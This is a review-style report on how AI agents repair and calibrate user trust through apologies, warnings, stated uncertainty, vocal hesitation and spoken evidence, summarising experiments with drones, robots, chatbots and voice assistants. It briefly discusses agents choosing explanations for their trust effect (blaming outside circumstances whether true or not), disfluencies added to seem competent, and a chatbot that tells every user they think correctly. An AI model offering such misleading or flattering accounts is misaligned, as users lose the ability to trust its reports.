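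The reply depends on the explanation being true. If the assistant misread figures for a reason other than handwriting, checking the handwritten ones would do no better than checking at random, and the user would trust the printed ones too much. Trust ratings won't show whether the explanation is true. *When Robots Say No* cites a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot strayed from its instructions, and explanations that blamed outside circumstances restored the most trust. A company that chose its agent's explanations by their effect on trust would therefore learn to blame outside circumstances, whether or not they were the cause.

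An explanation that announces a remedy needs even more care, because it encourages the user to trust the agent more than before the error. The delivery robots' message "A staff member has cleaned the lens" didn't predict better performance, since their success rate stayed at 75 percent. Each delivery also involved a robot with a different name, so the participant wouldn't meet the robot with the cleaned lens again.

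Ashktorab and colleagues say that to apologise effectively, an agent must detect the error, work out what was at fault, explain the cause and behave differently afterwards. None of the agents in these experiments had to find the cause of a mistake, because researchers had written the explanations in advance. A chatbot that can't tell why it went wrong would do better to admit that than to offer a plausible story. If it says "I don't know why I gave you an article that doesn't exist, so check the other sources I gave you", the user learns what to check next, even without an explanation.

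## Warning before an error compared with apologising after it

An agent that can tell when an error is likely can warn the user before they act on the answer, instead of waiting to apologise. Two experiments tested both warnings and apologies on the same error.

### A drone that searches a house

Kox's doctoral thesis, *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (2025), describes the more detailed of the two studies, which first appeared in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*. Participants watched videos of a walk through two abandoned houses in a virtual world. A small drone flew ahead and reported in a synthetic voice whether each floor was safe. On the first floor, it correctly warned of an obstacle. On the second, it reported that the way was clear, but the viewer then ran into a thief or a smoking bomb that failed to explode. On the third, it again reported that the way was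 clear, and participants rated their trust before finding out whether this was true.

Each house had a different drone. One gave its certainty with every report, as in "clearance detected for this environment with 70% certainty", while the other gave no figure. For half the participants, both drones apologised after the error, and for the other half they stayed silent. The apology gave a sensor fault as the cause, such as a "faulty signal from infrared camera", and added, "I am sorry this put you in danger." Participants rated eight statements, such as "The drone provides good advice", on a six-point scale. The experiment ran once with 64 civilians and once with 65 members of the Dutch military.

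| | Civilians | Military |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the error | 4.45 | 4.19 |
| Trust just after the error | 2.73 | 2.71 |
| Trust after the third report | 3.29 | 3.43 |
| Size of the drop | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Size of the recovery | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Average trust when the drone stated its certainty | 3.62 | 3.54 |
| Average trust when it did not | 3.36 | 3.35 |

Before the error, civilians trusted the two drones almost equally. Afterwards, they trusted the drone that had stated its certainty 0.43 points more than the other (p = 0.001), because trust in it had fallen by about 1.5 points, compared with 1.9 for the other. Trust then rose by 0.80 points if the drone apologised, a little under half of what had been lost, and by 0.34 points if it stayed silent, about a fifth (p = 0.03). Neither the statement of certainty nor the apology made the other significantly more or less effective.

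The thesis also reports that civilians trusted apologising drones more across all three ratings, 3.71 compared with 3.26. That overstates the effect of the apology, because the published averages imply that the apology group was already about 0.3 points ahead before the error. (By the second house, this group had heard the first drone apologise, which may explain some of the lead.)

On average, the military participants also had more trust in the drone that stated its certainty (p = 0.02). But stating certainty did not significantly affect the drop and recovery in trust (p = 0.09), and the apology did not significantly affect the recovery (p = 0.17). Some participants said that people in the military will admit "I was wrong" but rarely say "I am sorry". Kox concludes that an agent's wording should suit the culture of its users. This may be right, but the researchers analysed the two samples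 separately and did not test whether they differed. With only 30 to 35 military participants in each apology group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

The civilians' response to the apology is hard to justify as calibration. The drone had just said that its sensors caused the error, and it presumably used the same sensors to declare the next floor clear. The apology gave them a new reason to doubt that report, yet their trust rose more than twice as much as it did after silence. They only watched videos and made no decisions, so the experiment can't show whether they would have followed the drone upstairs.

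### The wrong drink

Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2010), in *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services*, surveyed 317 people about a fictional customer, Chris, who has a knee injury and asks a robot for a Coke. In most versions, the robot brings a Sprite. In half of these, it first warns, "OK, but it might be hard to identify Coke from other sodas." When Chris points out the mistake, the robot says only "OK", apologises, offers the drink free, or offers to go back and look again, depending on the version.

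The table shows ratings out of 5 for the versions with the wrong drink. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

| | No warning | Warning | Only "OK" afterwards | Apology afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot | 2.73 | 3.01* | 2.84 | 3.01 |
| Robot's competence | 3.03 | 3.27* | 2.99 | 3.27* |
| Liking for the robot | 3.28 | 3.61* | 3.40 | 3.72* |
| Chris's willingness to use it again | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.66 | 3.06* |

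The warning raised trust but not Chris's expected willingness to return, while the apology significantly raised willingness to return but not trust. Both effects were small compared with the drop caused by the error. When the robot brought the right drink, people rated their trust at 3.81 and Chris's willingness to return at 4.61. The offer to look again raised willingness to return to 3.12, slightly more than the apology did, perhaps because it was the only reply that might get Chris a Coke.

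The effect of the warning may not come entirely from the robot's words. Readers who saw the warning also learned from the story that the robot was confused because there were several cans, so they had an explanation for the error that other readers lacked. Lee and colleagues don't report how a warning and an apology worked together, and no version had a warning followed by the right drink.

### An assistant that is right half the time

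Designers can also warn people once, before they start using an agent. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested this with an assistant that highlights meeting requests in emails. They set its accuracy at only 50 percent because people in a pretest had expected about 75 percent. Before using it, some participants saw a gauge showing its accuracy, some saw examples of its judgements, and some got a slider for making it detect more or fewer requests. These cues were all on screen, so the study gives evidence about setting expectations early but did not test spoken warnings.

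People didn't fully believe the gauge. In the first experiment, those who saw it still expected the assistant to be right about 68 percent of the time, while those who didn't see it expected 79 percent.

In the main experiment, people handled 20 emails using one of two versions of a tool that highlighted meeting requests. Each version made ten errors. The first missed eight requests and wrongly highlighted two other sentences, while the second missed two requests and wrongly highlighted eight other sentences. Afterwards, users of the first version estimated that it was right 58 percent of the time, and users of the second estimated 71 percent. Kocielnik and colleagues think people minded the misses more because a wrong highlight is easy to ignore, while a missed request means scheduling the meeting by hand.

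Preparing people for errors raised their acceptance of the version that missed 8 of 13 meeting requests from 4.56 to 5.23 out of 7, but did not significantly change acceptance of the other version. The slider had the clearest effect, although it did not control which version people used, because that had already been assigned at random. People did not handle the emails significantly more accurately, so the preparation made them more content with the assistant that missed requests without helping them work around its errors.

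### Why admitting doubt can raise trust

In the civilian sample, a drone that stated how certain it was, and so admitted it might be wrong, at first earned the same trust as one that didn't. After the error, participants trusted it more than the other drone because their trust in it had fallen less.

This makes sense if people judge an agent by how much it claimed. Suppose a user thinks an agent is equally likely to be as reliable as it sounds or no better than a coin toss. A flat "The way is clear" might sound 98 percent reliable, while "clear with 70 percent certainty" sounds 70 percent reliable. If the report turns out to be wrong, Bayes' rule, which gives the odds after new evidence, says:

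chance that the agent is as reliable as it sounds = chance of an error if it is ÷ (chance of an error if it is + chance of an error from a coin toss)

For the flat report, this is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.50), or about 4 percent, and for the report with a figure, 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.50), or about 38 percent. If the report is right, the results are 66 percent for the flat report and 58 percent for the one with a figure. Admitting doubt therefore lets the agent keep much more trust after an error, although it gains less when it is right.

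Users are right to give this credit only if the stated certainty is accurate. Kox's drones gave their lowest certainty figure, 70 percent, with the wrong report only because the researchers had scripted it.

An agent may also seem more honest or easier to correct when it admits doubt. *Designing KRIYA* (2026) found that users of a wellbeing companion forgave imperfect inferences more readily when it presented them as hypotheses, disclosed its uncertainty and invited correction. Trust seemed to fall when the companion claimed more than its evidence supported. The stakes were low, though, and people may be less tolerant of an uncertain answer about a bomb.

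Warnings can also lower trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that warning people about the risks of using chatbots for health information lowered their trust and made them less willing to rely on the chatbots, follow their advice or share personal health details. *Judging interactions of a Chatbot* (2025) found that using colours to show whether a chatbot was about 75 or 25 percent certain had no significant effect on trust.

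These studies used different warnings, which may explain some of the disagreement. A general warning gives people a reason to be careful with every answer, but a certainty figure on one report also suggests that the agent can detect when it might be wrong. The results also depend on when trust is measured. Kox's civilian study would have found that stating uncertainty had no effect if it had measured trust only before the error.

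Higher trust after an error doesn't show that users can tell good advice from bad. Kox cites a driving experiment by Helldin and colleagues that offers better evidence. Drivers who could see the automated car's level of uncertainty spent more time on other tasks but also took control faster when they needed to. They seem to have relied on the car more when it could handle the driving and less when it couldn't.

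### How the two cues differ

Kox calls stating uncertainty "preventative" repair because it protects trust if the agent later makes an error, but de Visser and colleagues would class it as dampening. Because these labels differ, the table compares the cues by when the agent speaks.

| | Warning before a possible error | Apology after an error |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent must know | Which answers are most likely to be wrong | That an answer was wrong, and why, if it is to explain |
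| Cost of a needless one | The user checks or rejects a right answer | The user gives up a right answer they had accepted |
| Effect on the current answer | Can stop the user from acting on it | None, unless the agent also corrects it |
| Effect on later answers | Small, unless the warning describes a recurring weakness | Useful if it names a cause that may recur |
| Effect on the relationship | Softens the loss of trust if an error follows | Restores some goodwill and perhaps some belief in competence |

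An agent usually needs less knowledge to apologise than to warn. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* notes that robots can detect some of their failures with internal diagnostics and infer others from a person's gaze or facial expression. A chatbot often learns of an error when the user complains. A warning can cover errors that the user would never have noticed, but only if the agent's uncertainty predicts them well.

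A needless warning may affect reliance more than trust. The drone with certainty figures gave its correct first report "with 80% certainty" and lost no measurable trust among civilians. But in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, people accepted correct placements far less often when they came with needless hedges. A justified warning can also fail if the user can't do better than the agent. Poelitz and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which information about an AI's confidence did not improve decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

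The benefits of an apology may not last. Kox cites a theory that emotional messages such as "I'm sorry" take less thought to process than explanations, so they can work quickly even on busy people, but their effects may be less stable. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* partly fits this theory, since participants aged 18 to 24 quickly lost the trust that the apology had restored, while those aged 25 to 30 kept it. The researchers recommend that after as few as two errors a robot should switch to checking its work or asking a person to confirm it, which would improve the next answer more than another apology would.

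The content of an explanation can also damage the relationship. In another of Kox's experiments, an agent led its human partner into a hazard. When the agent explained that it had made an error, its partner's belief in its ability, benevolence and integrity recovered. When it said instead that it had deliberately put its partner at a disadvantage, belief in its ability recovered, but belief in its benevolence fell further. Kox leaves open whether people would keep relying on an agent they considered able but uncaring.

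### One misread date

Suppose a tenant wants to book a removal van, so she asks an assistant that reads rental contracts for the end date of her tenancy. The date in the contract is a handwritten "11 June", which the assistant misreads as 17 June.

| | Before she books | After the error comes to light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | "It ends on 17 June, but the date is handwritten and the 7 could be a 1." | Nothing, because she looked at the contract and saw the 11. | She books the van for the right day. |
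| Apology | "It ends on 17 June." | "I'm sorry, I read a handwritten 1 as a 7. Please check the other handwritten dates I gave you." | She has to rebook the van, but she catches the same mistake in her notice deadline. |
| Both | She gets the warning but is in a hurry and doesn't look. | "I'm sorry, that was the digit I wasn't sure about. Your notice deadline has one like it." | She has to rebook the van, but she checks the deadline and has a reason to heed the next warning. |

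Only the warning could have saved her first booking. If it had worked, there would have been nothing to apologise for, so she needs an apology as well only when she ignores the warning or it isn't clear enough. The apology can then connect the error to the doubt the assistant had expressed. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, people learned what an AI's confidence meant by finding out when it was right, and an apology that refers back to a warning could give her the same kind of feedback.

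In Kox's experiment, the drone that had said "70% certainty" used the same apology as the drone that had given no figure. The apology did not mention the earlier warning, so the experiment does not show whether mentioning it would make an apology work better.

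## Hesitation and human-likeness in synthetic voices

Kox's drone expressed uncertainty in words by reporting "70% certainty", but a spoken agent also has a tone of voice. People who are unsure of an answer tend to pause, say "um", slow down and let their pitch rise at the end. If listeners interpret these signs the same way in a machine, a voice assistant could convey doubt without frequent verbal hedges.

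### How listeners hear doubt

*Processing of prosodic cues of uncertainty in autistic and non-autistic adults* (Bellinghausen, Schröder and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier studies of people answering questions. Smith and Clark found that speakers marked their uncertainty with phrases such as "I guess", "uh" and "um", pauses and rising pitch. Brennan and Williams repeated the study and played the recordings to other people, who heard doubt in hedges, delays and rising pitch.

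Bellinghausen and colleagues then tested three of these signs with a robot. In their recordings, a research assistant shows the robot pictures of fruit and vegetables and asks, in German, "What do you see?" The robot answers in a synthetic voice with one word, such as "Bananas". In some recordings, it waits four seconds before answering instead of one, says "uh" first, or ends on a rising pitch instead of a falling one. The 56 listeners, half of them autistic, rated each answer from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain).

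| How the robot answered | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No sign of doubt | 4.18 |
| Slight rise in pitch | 3.34 |
| Long pause | 3.21 |
| Steep rise in pitch | 2.73 |
| "Uh" | 2.48 |
| "Uh" and a long pause | 2.14 |
| Long pause and a steep rise | 2.02 |
| "Uh" and a steep rise | 1.91 |
| All three | 1.59 |

Every sign made the robot sound less certain, and two signs generally had a stronger effect than one. A designer could therefore express several degrees of doubt by voice alone, although the difference between two signs and three was too small to be statistically significant. Autistic listeners heard slightly less doubt than the others (2.46 compared with 2.13 across the eight doubtful versions), but this difference was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

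A long pause is a risk for any voice assistant because it may have a cause other than doubt, such as a slow connection. If the connection delays some answers at random, a listener who takes the delays for doubt will reject right and wrong answers alike, as Ann did after her general warning.

A voice can also show which word is in doubt. Bellinghausen and colleagues cite a study by Betz and colleagues in which listeners heard phrases like "the green tree" with one sound drawn out. Listeners thought the speaker was unsure about a word when its start was stretched, and about the next word when its end was stretched. An assistant reading out a rental contract could use this to show that it is unsure about the rent but not the address, which a hedge at the start of the sentence can't do.

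### Sounding unsure and sounding dishonest

These signs may also make an agent seem less honest. In *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021) randomly altered the pitch, loudness and speed of made-up words, then played 880 pairs of them to 20 French speakers. In one session listeners chose the word in each pair that sounded more certain, and in another, a week apart, the one that sounded more dishonest. The researchers then compared the chosen words with the others.

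Words sounded doubtful when the pitch rose, the syllables began softly and the speech was slow, and almost the same pattern sounded dishonest. Listeners' choices in the two sessions matched on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. That is high, given that people who judged a pair twice for the same quality repeated their choice only 66 to 70 percent of the time.

Context seems to affect how listeners judge a speaker's honesty more than how they judge certainty. In a second experiment, people who believed the speakers were answering questions of varying difficulty heard the pattern as doubt. Those who believed the speakers might be bluffing at poker disagreed about whether it meant a lie. Goupil and colleagues tested only human voices, but a user who thinks a company's assistant is trying to sell something might judge its hesitation more harshly than a user who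 thinks it is doing its best.

Tyulina, Emmanouil and Levitan (2024), in *Understanding Linguistic and Visual Factors that Affect Human Trust Perception*, also found lower trust in hesitant human speech. They asked 150 people to rate the trustworthiness of short voice clips paired with photographs of faces. Ratings tended to be lower when the clip had more filler words (a correlation of −0.22) or the speaker was slower to start (−0.23). Each accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in ratings. Still, a designer who knew this research would expect an "um" to lower trust.

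### A partner that says "um"

Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) expected the same result in *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* but found something different. Participants played an online game with a speech agent, using a five-by-five grid of line drawings of objects such as bones, hammers and cars. They took turns, with the participant naming a highlighted drawing for the agent to find and the agent then naming one for the participant to click. Some squares were visible to only one of them.

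The agent spoke through recordings of a synthetic voice modelled on the spontaneous speech of an Irish man. It spoke fluently to 30 of the 56 people in the analysis, and to the other 26 it hesitated with "uh" or "um" at the start of what it said. Everyone filled in the same questionnaire before and after the game. Nine items covered the agent's competence and dependability, and the rest covered how human-like and flexible it seemed.

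After the game, ratings of competence and dependability fell for the fluent agent (p < 0.001) but barely changed for the hesitant one (p = 0.83). The other ratings showed no significant differences. Jacka and colleagues suggest that the hesitant voice suited a game in which each player could see only part of the board, while the fluent voice seemed out of place.

Participants filled in the first questionnaire before they had heard the agent, so they were rating what they expected of speech agents in general. The fluent agent then fell short of those expectations, while the hesitant one met them. The "um" was therefore associated with the absence of a drop in ratings, not with a rise. Nobody interviewed the participants to find out why the fluent voice disappointed them. The hesitant agent didn't seem more human than the fluent one, which counts against the explanation that a voice built from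 spontaneous speech sounds odd without hesitation.

The study provides no evidence that hesitation helps people decide what to believe. Participants never learned whether they had clicked the right drawing, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone doubted the agent's descriptions. Nothing in the experiment indicated that one agent was more reliable than the other, so at least one group's ratings must have changed for reasons unrelated to performance. Jacka and colleagues warn that using disfluencies to make an agent seem more competent could be a problem in healthcare, education and finance.

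The researchers did measure one kind of behaviour, how participants worded their own descriptions. When a grid held two bones of different sizes and the agent could see only the smaller one, the word "small" didn't help the agent, but participants often used it anyway. They seemed to do so slightly more with the hesitant agent, but the estimates were too imprecise to show whether hesitation made a difference.

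Listeners in the fruit experiment heard "uh" as doubt, yet "um" did not lower listeners' opinion of the agent here. The two results can both be right, because the first is about a single answer and the second is about the speaker. A person who hesitates over a hard question may seem less sure of the answer and therefore more careful. Similarly, Kox's civilians kept more trust in the drone that had admitted it might be wrong. To test this explanation, researchers would have to ask the same listeners about both the answer and the agent.

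### Two reasons to add an "um"

Designers also add hesitations for reasons unrelated to doubt. Jacka and colleagues cite research on using artificial disfluencies to hold users' attention, make a voice sound natural or manage turn-taking. *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023), a review of research on "uh" and "um", calls for more study of the trade-off between naturalness and safety, since an agent may sound confident when its facts are wrong.

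Using hesitation to warn of a doubtful answer and using it to sound human interfere with each other. Suppose the agent that warned before 20 of its 30 wrong answers and 14 of its 70 right ones says "um" as its warning. Then 59 percent of the answers after an "um" are wrong. Now the designer finds the voice stiff and adds an "um" to half the remaining answers at random, 5 of them wrong and 28 right. Only 37 percent of the answers after an "um" are now wrong, not much above the 30 percent for all answers. Fluent answers are still wrong 15 percent of the time, but the listener has half as many of them to rely on.

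Martins, Pisaia and colleagues (2026) built software to detect hesitancy in videos of people. In *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition*, they distinguish uncertainty, a state of the speaker, from disfluency, an audible event. The two are loosely linked in people. Goupil and colleagues think the sound of doubt probably comes from mental effort and its effects on the voice, so a speaker doesn't have to produce it on purpose. A synthetic voice has no such link unless a designer builds one, for instance by having the agent hesitate when its confidence score is low. Like the puzzle partner's hedges, its hesitations would then indicate its errors only as reliably as the score does.

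### Adding a voice and saying "I"

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) tested whether a voice alone changes how people judge an agent's answers. Each of 2,165 American adults put 20 ready-made questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking to what looked like a chatbot. Half only read the answers, and the other half also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. The answers opened with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

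People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate (p < 0.001). The effect was larger for health questions and smaller for medication and career questions. But the voice had no overall effect on how risky people thought it would be to rely on a wrong answer, whether they said they would check answers elsewhere, or how trustworthy they rated the system as a whole.

All participants received the same answers, so any rise in perceived accuracy reflected a general tendency to believe the system more. Their intention to check the answers is somewhat reassuring, because people who believe an answer slightly more but look it up just as often are no worse off. However, participants only stated this intention and had nothing to look up.

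The voice also made the system seem more human, but it did not raise ratings of trustworthiness. People who saw the system as more human still tended to rate it as more trustworthy, perhaps because people who readily see a machine as human also readily trust it, whether or not it speaks.

The word "I" had no overall effect, but it made answers about medications seem more accurate and less risky, and answers about careers less accurate and more risky. The researchers speculate that "I" made the system sound like an expert on medications, where its answers were detailed, but made its career advice sound like an opinion. They also suggest participants may have stopped noticing the word after hearing or reading it at the start of every answer.

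That last point also applies to hedges if an agent uses the same one each time. Kim and colleagues tested "I'm not sure, but", which pairs "I" with an admission of doubt, whereas "Here's what I found" uses "I" without admitting any. A spoken "I'm not sure" combines a voice that may raise perceived accuracy, a pronoun whose effect depends on the topic, and a hedge that should lower reliance. None of these experiments separates the effects of the three.

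### Whether people follow spoken advice

Very few experiments vary a voice agent's hesitations or spoken hedges and measure how often people accept its right and wrong answers. Recent work on synthetic voices mostly collects ratings. *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* (Chen, Pell and Jiang, 2025) used 16 rating scales, and Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann studied how trustworthy human and synthetic voices sound. Two experiments from 2025 recorded whether people followed a robot's spoken advice, but they varied how natural the voice was rather than how sure it sounded.

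The first study, *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (Romeo, Torre and colleagues, 2025), had 60 people guide a humanoid robot, Pepper, through a maze from the next room. At each junction the robot recommended a direction, and at fixed points its recommendation led to a dead end. It spoke either in its own metallic, childlike voice or in a newer, more human one, at the same speed. After a wrong turn it blamed its sensors and the maze, promised to do better, or denied being at fault. The table gives the share of recommendations that people followed over the whole game, calculated from the published counts.

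| After a wrong turn, the robot | Pepper's own voice | Newer voice |
|---|---|---|
| Blamed its sensors and the maze | 88% | 87% |
| Promised to do better | 87% | 79% |
| Denied fault | 81% | 90% |
| **All recommendations** | **85%** | **85%** |

Romeo and colleagues report that people followed the newer voice more but favoured the older one in the questionnaire. The totals don't support the claim that people followed the newer voice more. The effect of voice in the statistical model is the same size as the gap among people who heard the denial, so it seems to describe that group alone. People who heard the promise followed the older voice more. A safer conclusion is that the effect of the voice depended on what the robot said with it, though this rests on only ten people for each combination. The totals also mix good recommendations with bad ones, so they can't show whether either voice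 helped people avoid the dead ends.

In the other experiment, *Influence of Robots' Voice Naturalness on Trust and Compliance* (Becker, Braach and colleagues, 2025), 68 people played Battleship with a robot assistant that repeatedly gave wrong advice. They were more likely to rely on it when it had a natural voice than a mechanical one, though the voice had no direct effect on trust. Becker and colleagues think natural voices might not lead to over-reliance, and note that they are easier to understand. But relying more on a robot that keeps giving wrong advice is a bad sign, regardless of how much people say they trust it.

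A voice can also strengthen trust that an agent has earned. *Believing Anthropomorphism* cites an investment game by Torre and colleagues, in which people invested more money with an agent with a standard southern British accent than with one with a regional accent, such as Liverpool or Birmingham. This happened only when the agent gave them good returns.

### When the words and the voice disagree

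A voice assistant might say "I'm not sure, but I think it ends on 17 June" in the same even tone it uses for the time of day. That tone may weaken the hedge by making the assistant sound confident, though none of the experiments described here tested this. Goupil and colleagues cite research in which listeners took speech that was meant to be neutral as a sign of certainty. *Segmental and suprasegmental encoding of speaker confidence in Wuxi dialect vowels*, a study of a Chinese dialect, reports earlier findings that neutral speech sounded nearly as confident as speech meant to sound confident, and about as believable.

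The opposite mismatch, an unhedged statement in a wavering voice, might do more damage. Listeners could hear doubt and check the answer, which would be useful if the answer was unreliable. But they could also suspect the speaker of hiding something, because doubt and dishonesty sound so alike.

An experiment could settle much of this by presenting each answer in four versions, with and without a hedge, in an even voice and in a doubtful one. Some answers would have to be wrong, and participants would have to choose whether to accept each answer or look it up. If the effects of words and voice simply add up, as those of the robot's pauses and "uh" did, a hedge in a doubtful voice should prompt the most checking. If listeners go by the voice when the two conflict, a hedge in an even voice should prompt hardly more checking than no hedge. The researchers would need good control over the voice.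 Bellinghausen and colleagues say that modern synthesisers usually can't change pitch without disturbing other qualities, so they chose one that models the human vocal tract.

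## Design frameworks for agents that can only speak

A doubtful tone can make a listener suspicious of an answer, but the listener still needs details to work out what is wrong with it. Details are hard to take in by ear because speech comes at the agent's pace and is gone once spoken. Listeners can't go back to a date or skip a paragraph, as they could with text on a screen.

González, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, cite research showing that people tend to remember less of what they hear than of what they read, and that some people benefit less from hearing a passage again than from rereading it. In one study, listeners could concentrate fully for only about two minutes. González and colleagues expect users of voice assistants to lose full concentration sooner, because they may be on the move or distracted.

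Speech also hides what an agent can do. Seymour and Such (2023) point out in *Ignorance is Bliss?* that a menu shows people which settings they can change, and that this is hard to reproduce in conversation.

Suppose a traveller asks a smart speaker for a cheap flight to Helsinki on 30 March and says he will have a suitcase. The agent replies, "I understand. The cheapest flight is 140 euros and leaves at 6:40 in the morning. Shall I book it?" The answer sounds fine, but the agent misheard "thirtieth" as "thirteenth", left out the airline's 45-euro suitcase fee, and searched only four airlines. A booking website could show him the date, the luggage rules and the list of airlines on one page, but with a smart speaker he can check only what the agent mentions.

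### How much evidence to read aloud

González and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that measured whether spoken wording helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each of 525 participants decided whether to accept an AI system's answers to 40 questions that Google users had asked. The system, now very old, had found the answers in Wikipedia, and half of them were right. Participants gained 15 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for rejecting an answer.

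Some participants heard a synthetic voice give only the answer. Others also heard how confident the system was, as in "I am 60 percent confident that the answer is". Some of these also heard evidence: one sentence from the article, the whole passage around it, or a one-sentence summary the researchers wrote. Two more groups read the sentence or the passage on a screen. The table shows how often people made the right decision, by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

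| What came with the answer | Spoken | On screen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.2% | not tested |
| Confidence | 68.1% | not tested |
| Confidence and one sentence of evidence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Confidence and a summary of the evidence | 71.3% | not tested |
| Confidence and the whole passage | 70.4% | 77.6% |

Hearing the system's confidence helped people judge its answers, and hearing a sentence of evidence helped further (p < 0.01 for both). People who heard the sentence accepted 34 percent of the wrong answers and about 85 percent of the right ones, compared with 40 percent and about 76 percent for those who heard only the confidence figure. (The figures for right answers follow from the others, because half the answers were right.) The sentence therefore made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ rose from about 1.0 to 1.5), not just warier.

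Reading the whole passage aloud lost most of this benefit. It took 30 to 40 seconds, versus about 15 for the sentence, and listeners did not do significantly better with it than with the confidence figure alone (p = 0.9). People who read the same passage on a screen did significantly better than those who heard it. Nearly 65 percent of listeners found it too long, while over 85 percent of readers thought it was the right length. The summary was as short as the sentence but contained more information, and it didn't clearly improve on the confidence figure either. Spoken explanations may therefore fail if they are too dense or too long.

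Evidence can also mislead users. Asked who the patron saint of adoptive parents is, the system wrongly answered Saint Anthony of Padua and quoted a sentence that describes him as a Portuguese priest and friar but doesn't mention adoption. Plausible but irrelevant explanations like this accounted for 60 to 65 percent of people's errors, and they misled readers as well as listeners.

Participants couldn't look anything up and hadn't asked the questions themselves, so people at home might behave differently. Participants' own ratings would have been a poor guide to what worked, because at least 80 percent found the confidence figure and each kind of evidence helpful, with little difference between them.

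The traveller's agent could also give evidence: "The airline lists a seat on Saturday the thirteenth of March for 140 euros." He can check that date against the one he requested, as the Helpers in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues could check a described piece against the target.

### Letting the user steer

*Conversational Agents Trust Calibration* (Dubiel, Daronnat and Leiva, 2022) makes four suggestions for stopping people from trusting spoken agents too much, with sample dialogues about restaurants, takeaways, cinema tickets and a flight. The table adapts the suggestions to the traveller's booking.

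| Suggestion | What the agent might say | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Let the user control the agent's features | "Shall I choose a flight, or read you the options?" | None directly |
| Prompt the user to reflect | "Before I book, why do you want this flight?" | The date, if his answer happens to mention it |
| Explain defaults and ask for preferences ("ethical personalisation") | "I leave luggage out of the price by default. Shall I add a suitcase?" | The missing 45 euros |
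| Help the user to scrutinise results | "I've sent the full list to your phone." | All three, if he looks |

Explaining a default is the most useful of these for an agent that can only speak. In Dubiel and colleagues' example, an agent spends 25 dollars on a cinema ticket because the cinema reserves seats in its luxury area by default. If the agent mentions this before buying, the user asks for the cheapest seat and can have one for 18 dollars, and the agent remembers the preference.

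Asking users why they want something is less relevant to trust. In the sample dialogue, the agent remarks that the user is ordering fast food for the fourth time that week and offers healthier alternatives. This concerns the user's habits rather than the agent's reliability. Dubiel and colleagues also admit that it might seem confrontational.

The fourth suggestion is for the agent to send detailed information to a nearby computer, phone or watch. Dubiel and colleagues reason that too much spoken detail would overload the listener. Using a screen is sensible for someone with a phone in reach, but it doesn't help a person who is driving or can't see the screen.

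Their flight dialogue includes a good line that works by voice alone. When the user asks whether there is anything cheaper, the agent replies that there may be, explains that it can't access every provider, and suggests contacting them. In a few seconds, the user learns the limit of the search and what to do about it. The agent also says "em" and stretches a syllable to signal doubt, but there is much less evidence for that method. The agent admits the limit only because the user asked about cheaper options, so a traveller who doesn't think to ask may not learn of it.

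Dubiel and colleagues did not test any of the four suggestions with users, and the studies they cite support the suggestions only indirectly. In one study, people felt less in control when a search agent volunteered results, so they trusted it less. Giving users more control might therefore raise their trust, although the paper is mainly concerned with trust that is already too high. The suggestion to ask people to explain a purchase is based on research on impulse buying that did not involve an agent, including a survey of 81 people.

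*Trust by Design* (Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel, 2026) takes the idea of prompting reflection much further. It presents CASELy, a text chatbot that helps students reflect on social and emotional skills. A student responds to a realistic scenario from university life, gets an automated analysis of the response, and then answers open questions based on what they wrote. The chatbot asks Socratic questions one at a time, gives no advice or interpretations, and finishes with a summary in the student's own words. Hassan and colleagues hope that people won't over-rely on an agent that never acts as an authority.

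The CASELy pilot had four students. On a scale from −3 to 3, the three who had the dialogue rated their experience 1.50 on average, and the one who didn't rated it 0. The pilot was too small to show even that people like the dialogue, and it did not measure whether anyone's reliance was appropriate.

Hassan and colleagues also present one student's interview comment as a sign that CASELy doesn't flatter people. But the student said that whether or not you think correctly, "he tells you that you think correctly", which sounds like an agent that agrees with everyone.

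A Socratic booking agent might ask, "What matters most to you about this trip?" The answer could reveal a useful preference, such as arriving before noon. But the agent must state a date and a price to sell a ticket, and an open question doesn't reveal an error in either. A narrow question about something the agent may have misheard, such as "Did you say Saturday the thirteenth?", would help more.

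### From a display to a voice

*A design methodology for trust cue calibration in cognitive agents* (de Visser, Cohen and colleagues, 2014) presents a method for designing visual cues that show an operator how risky and uncertain a system's information is, so that it seems as trustworthy as it really is. The example is a system that manages missions for several unmanned vehicles. The method includes a list of the information that can influence a judgement of trust, with sample cues for five levels of evidence, and aims to support the operator through every phase of a mission.

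A display can keep all these cues in view, but a voice has to give them one at a time. A designer who wanted to use the method for speech would have to decide which cue the user needs in each phase. For a flight booking, the result might look like this:

| Phase | What a screen could keep in view | What a voice could say at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the request | The date in a box | "Saturday the thirteenth of March. Is that right?" |
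| Searching | The airlines it can search, with the others greyed out | "I can search four airlines." |
| Comparing fares | A bar beside each price, showing how likely it is to change | "This price may go up before you pay", but only if that is likely |
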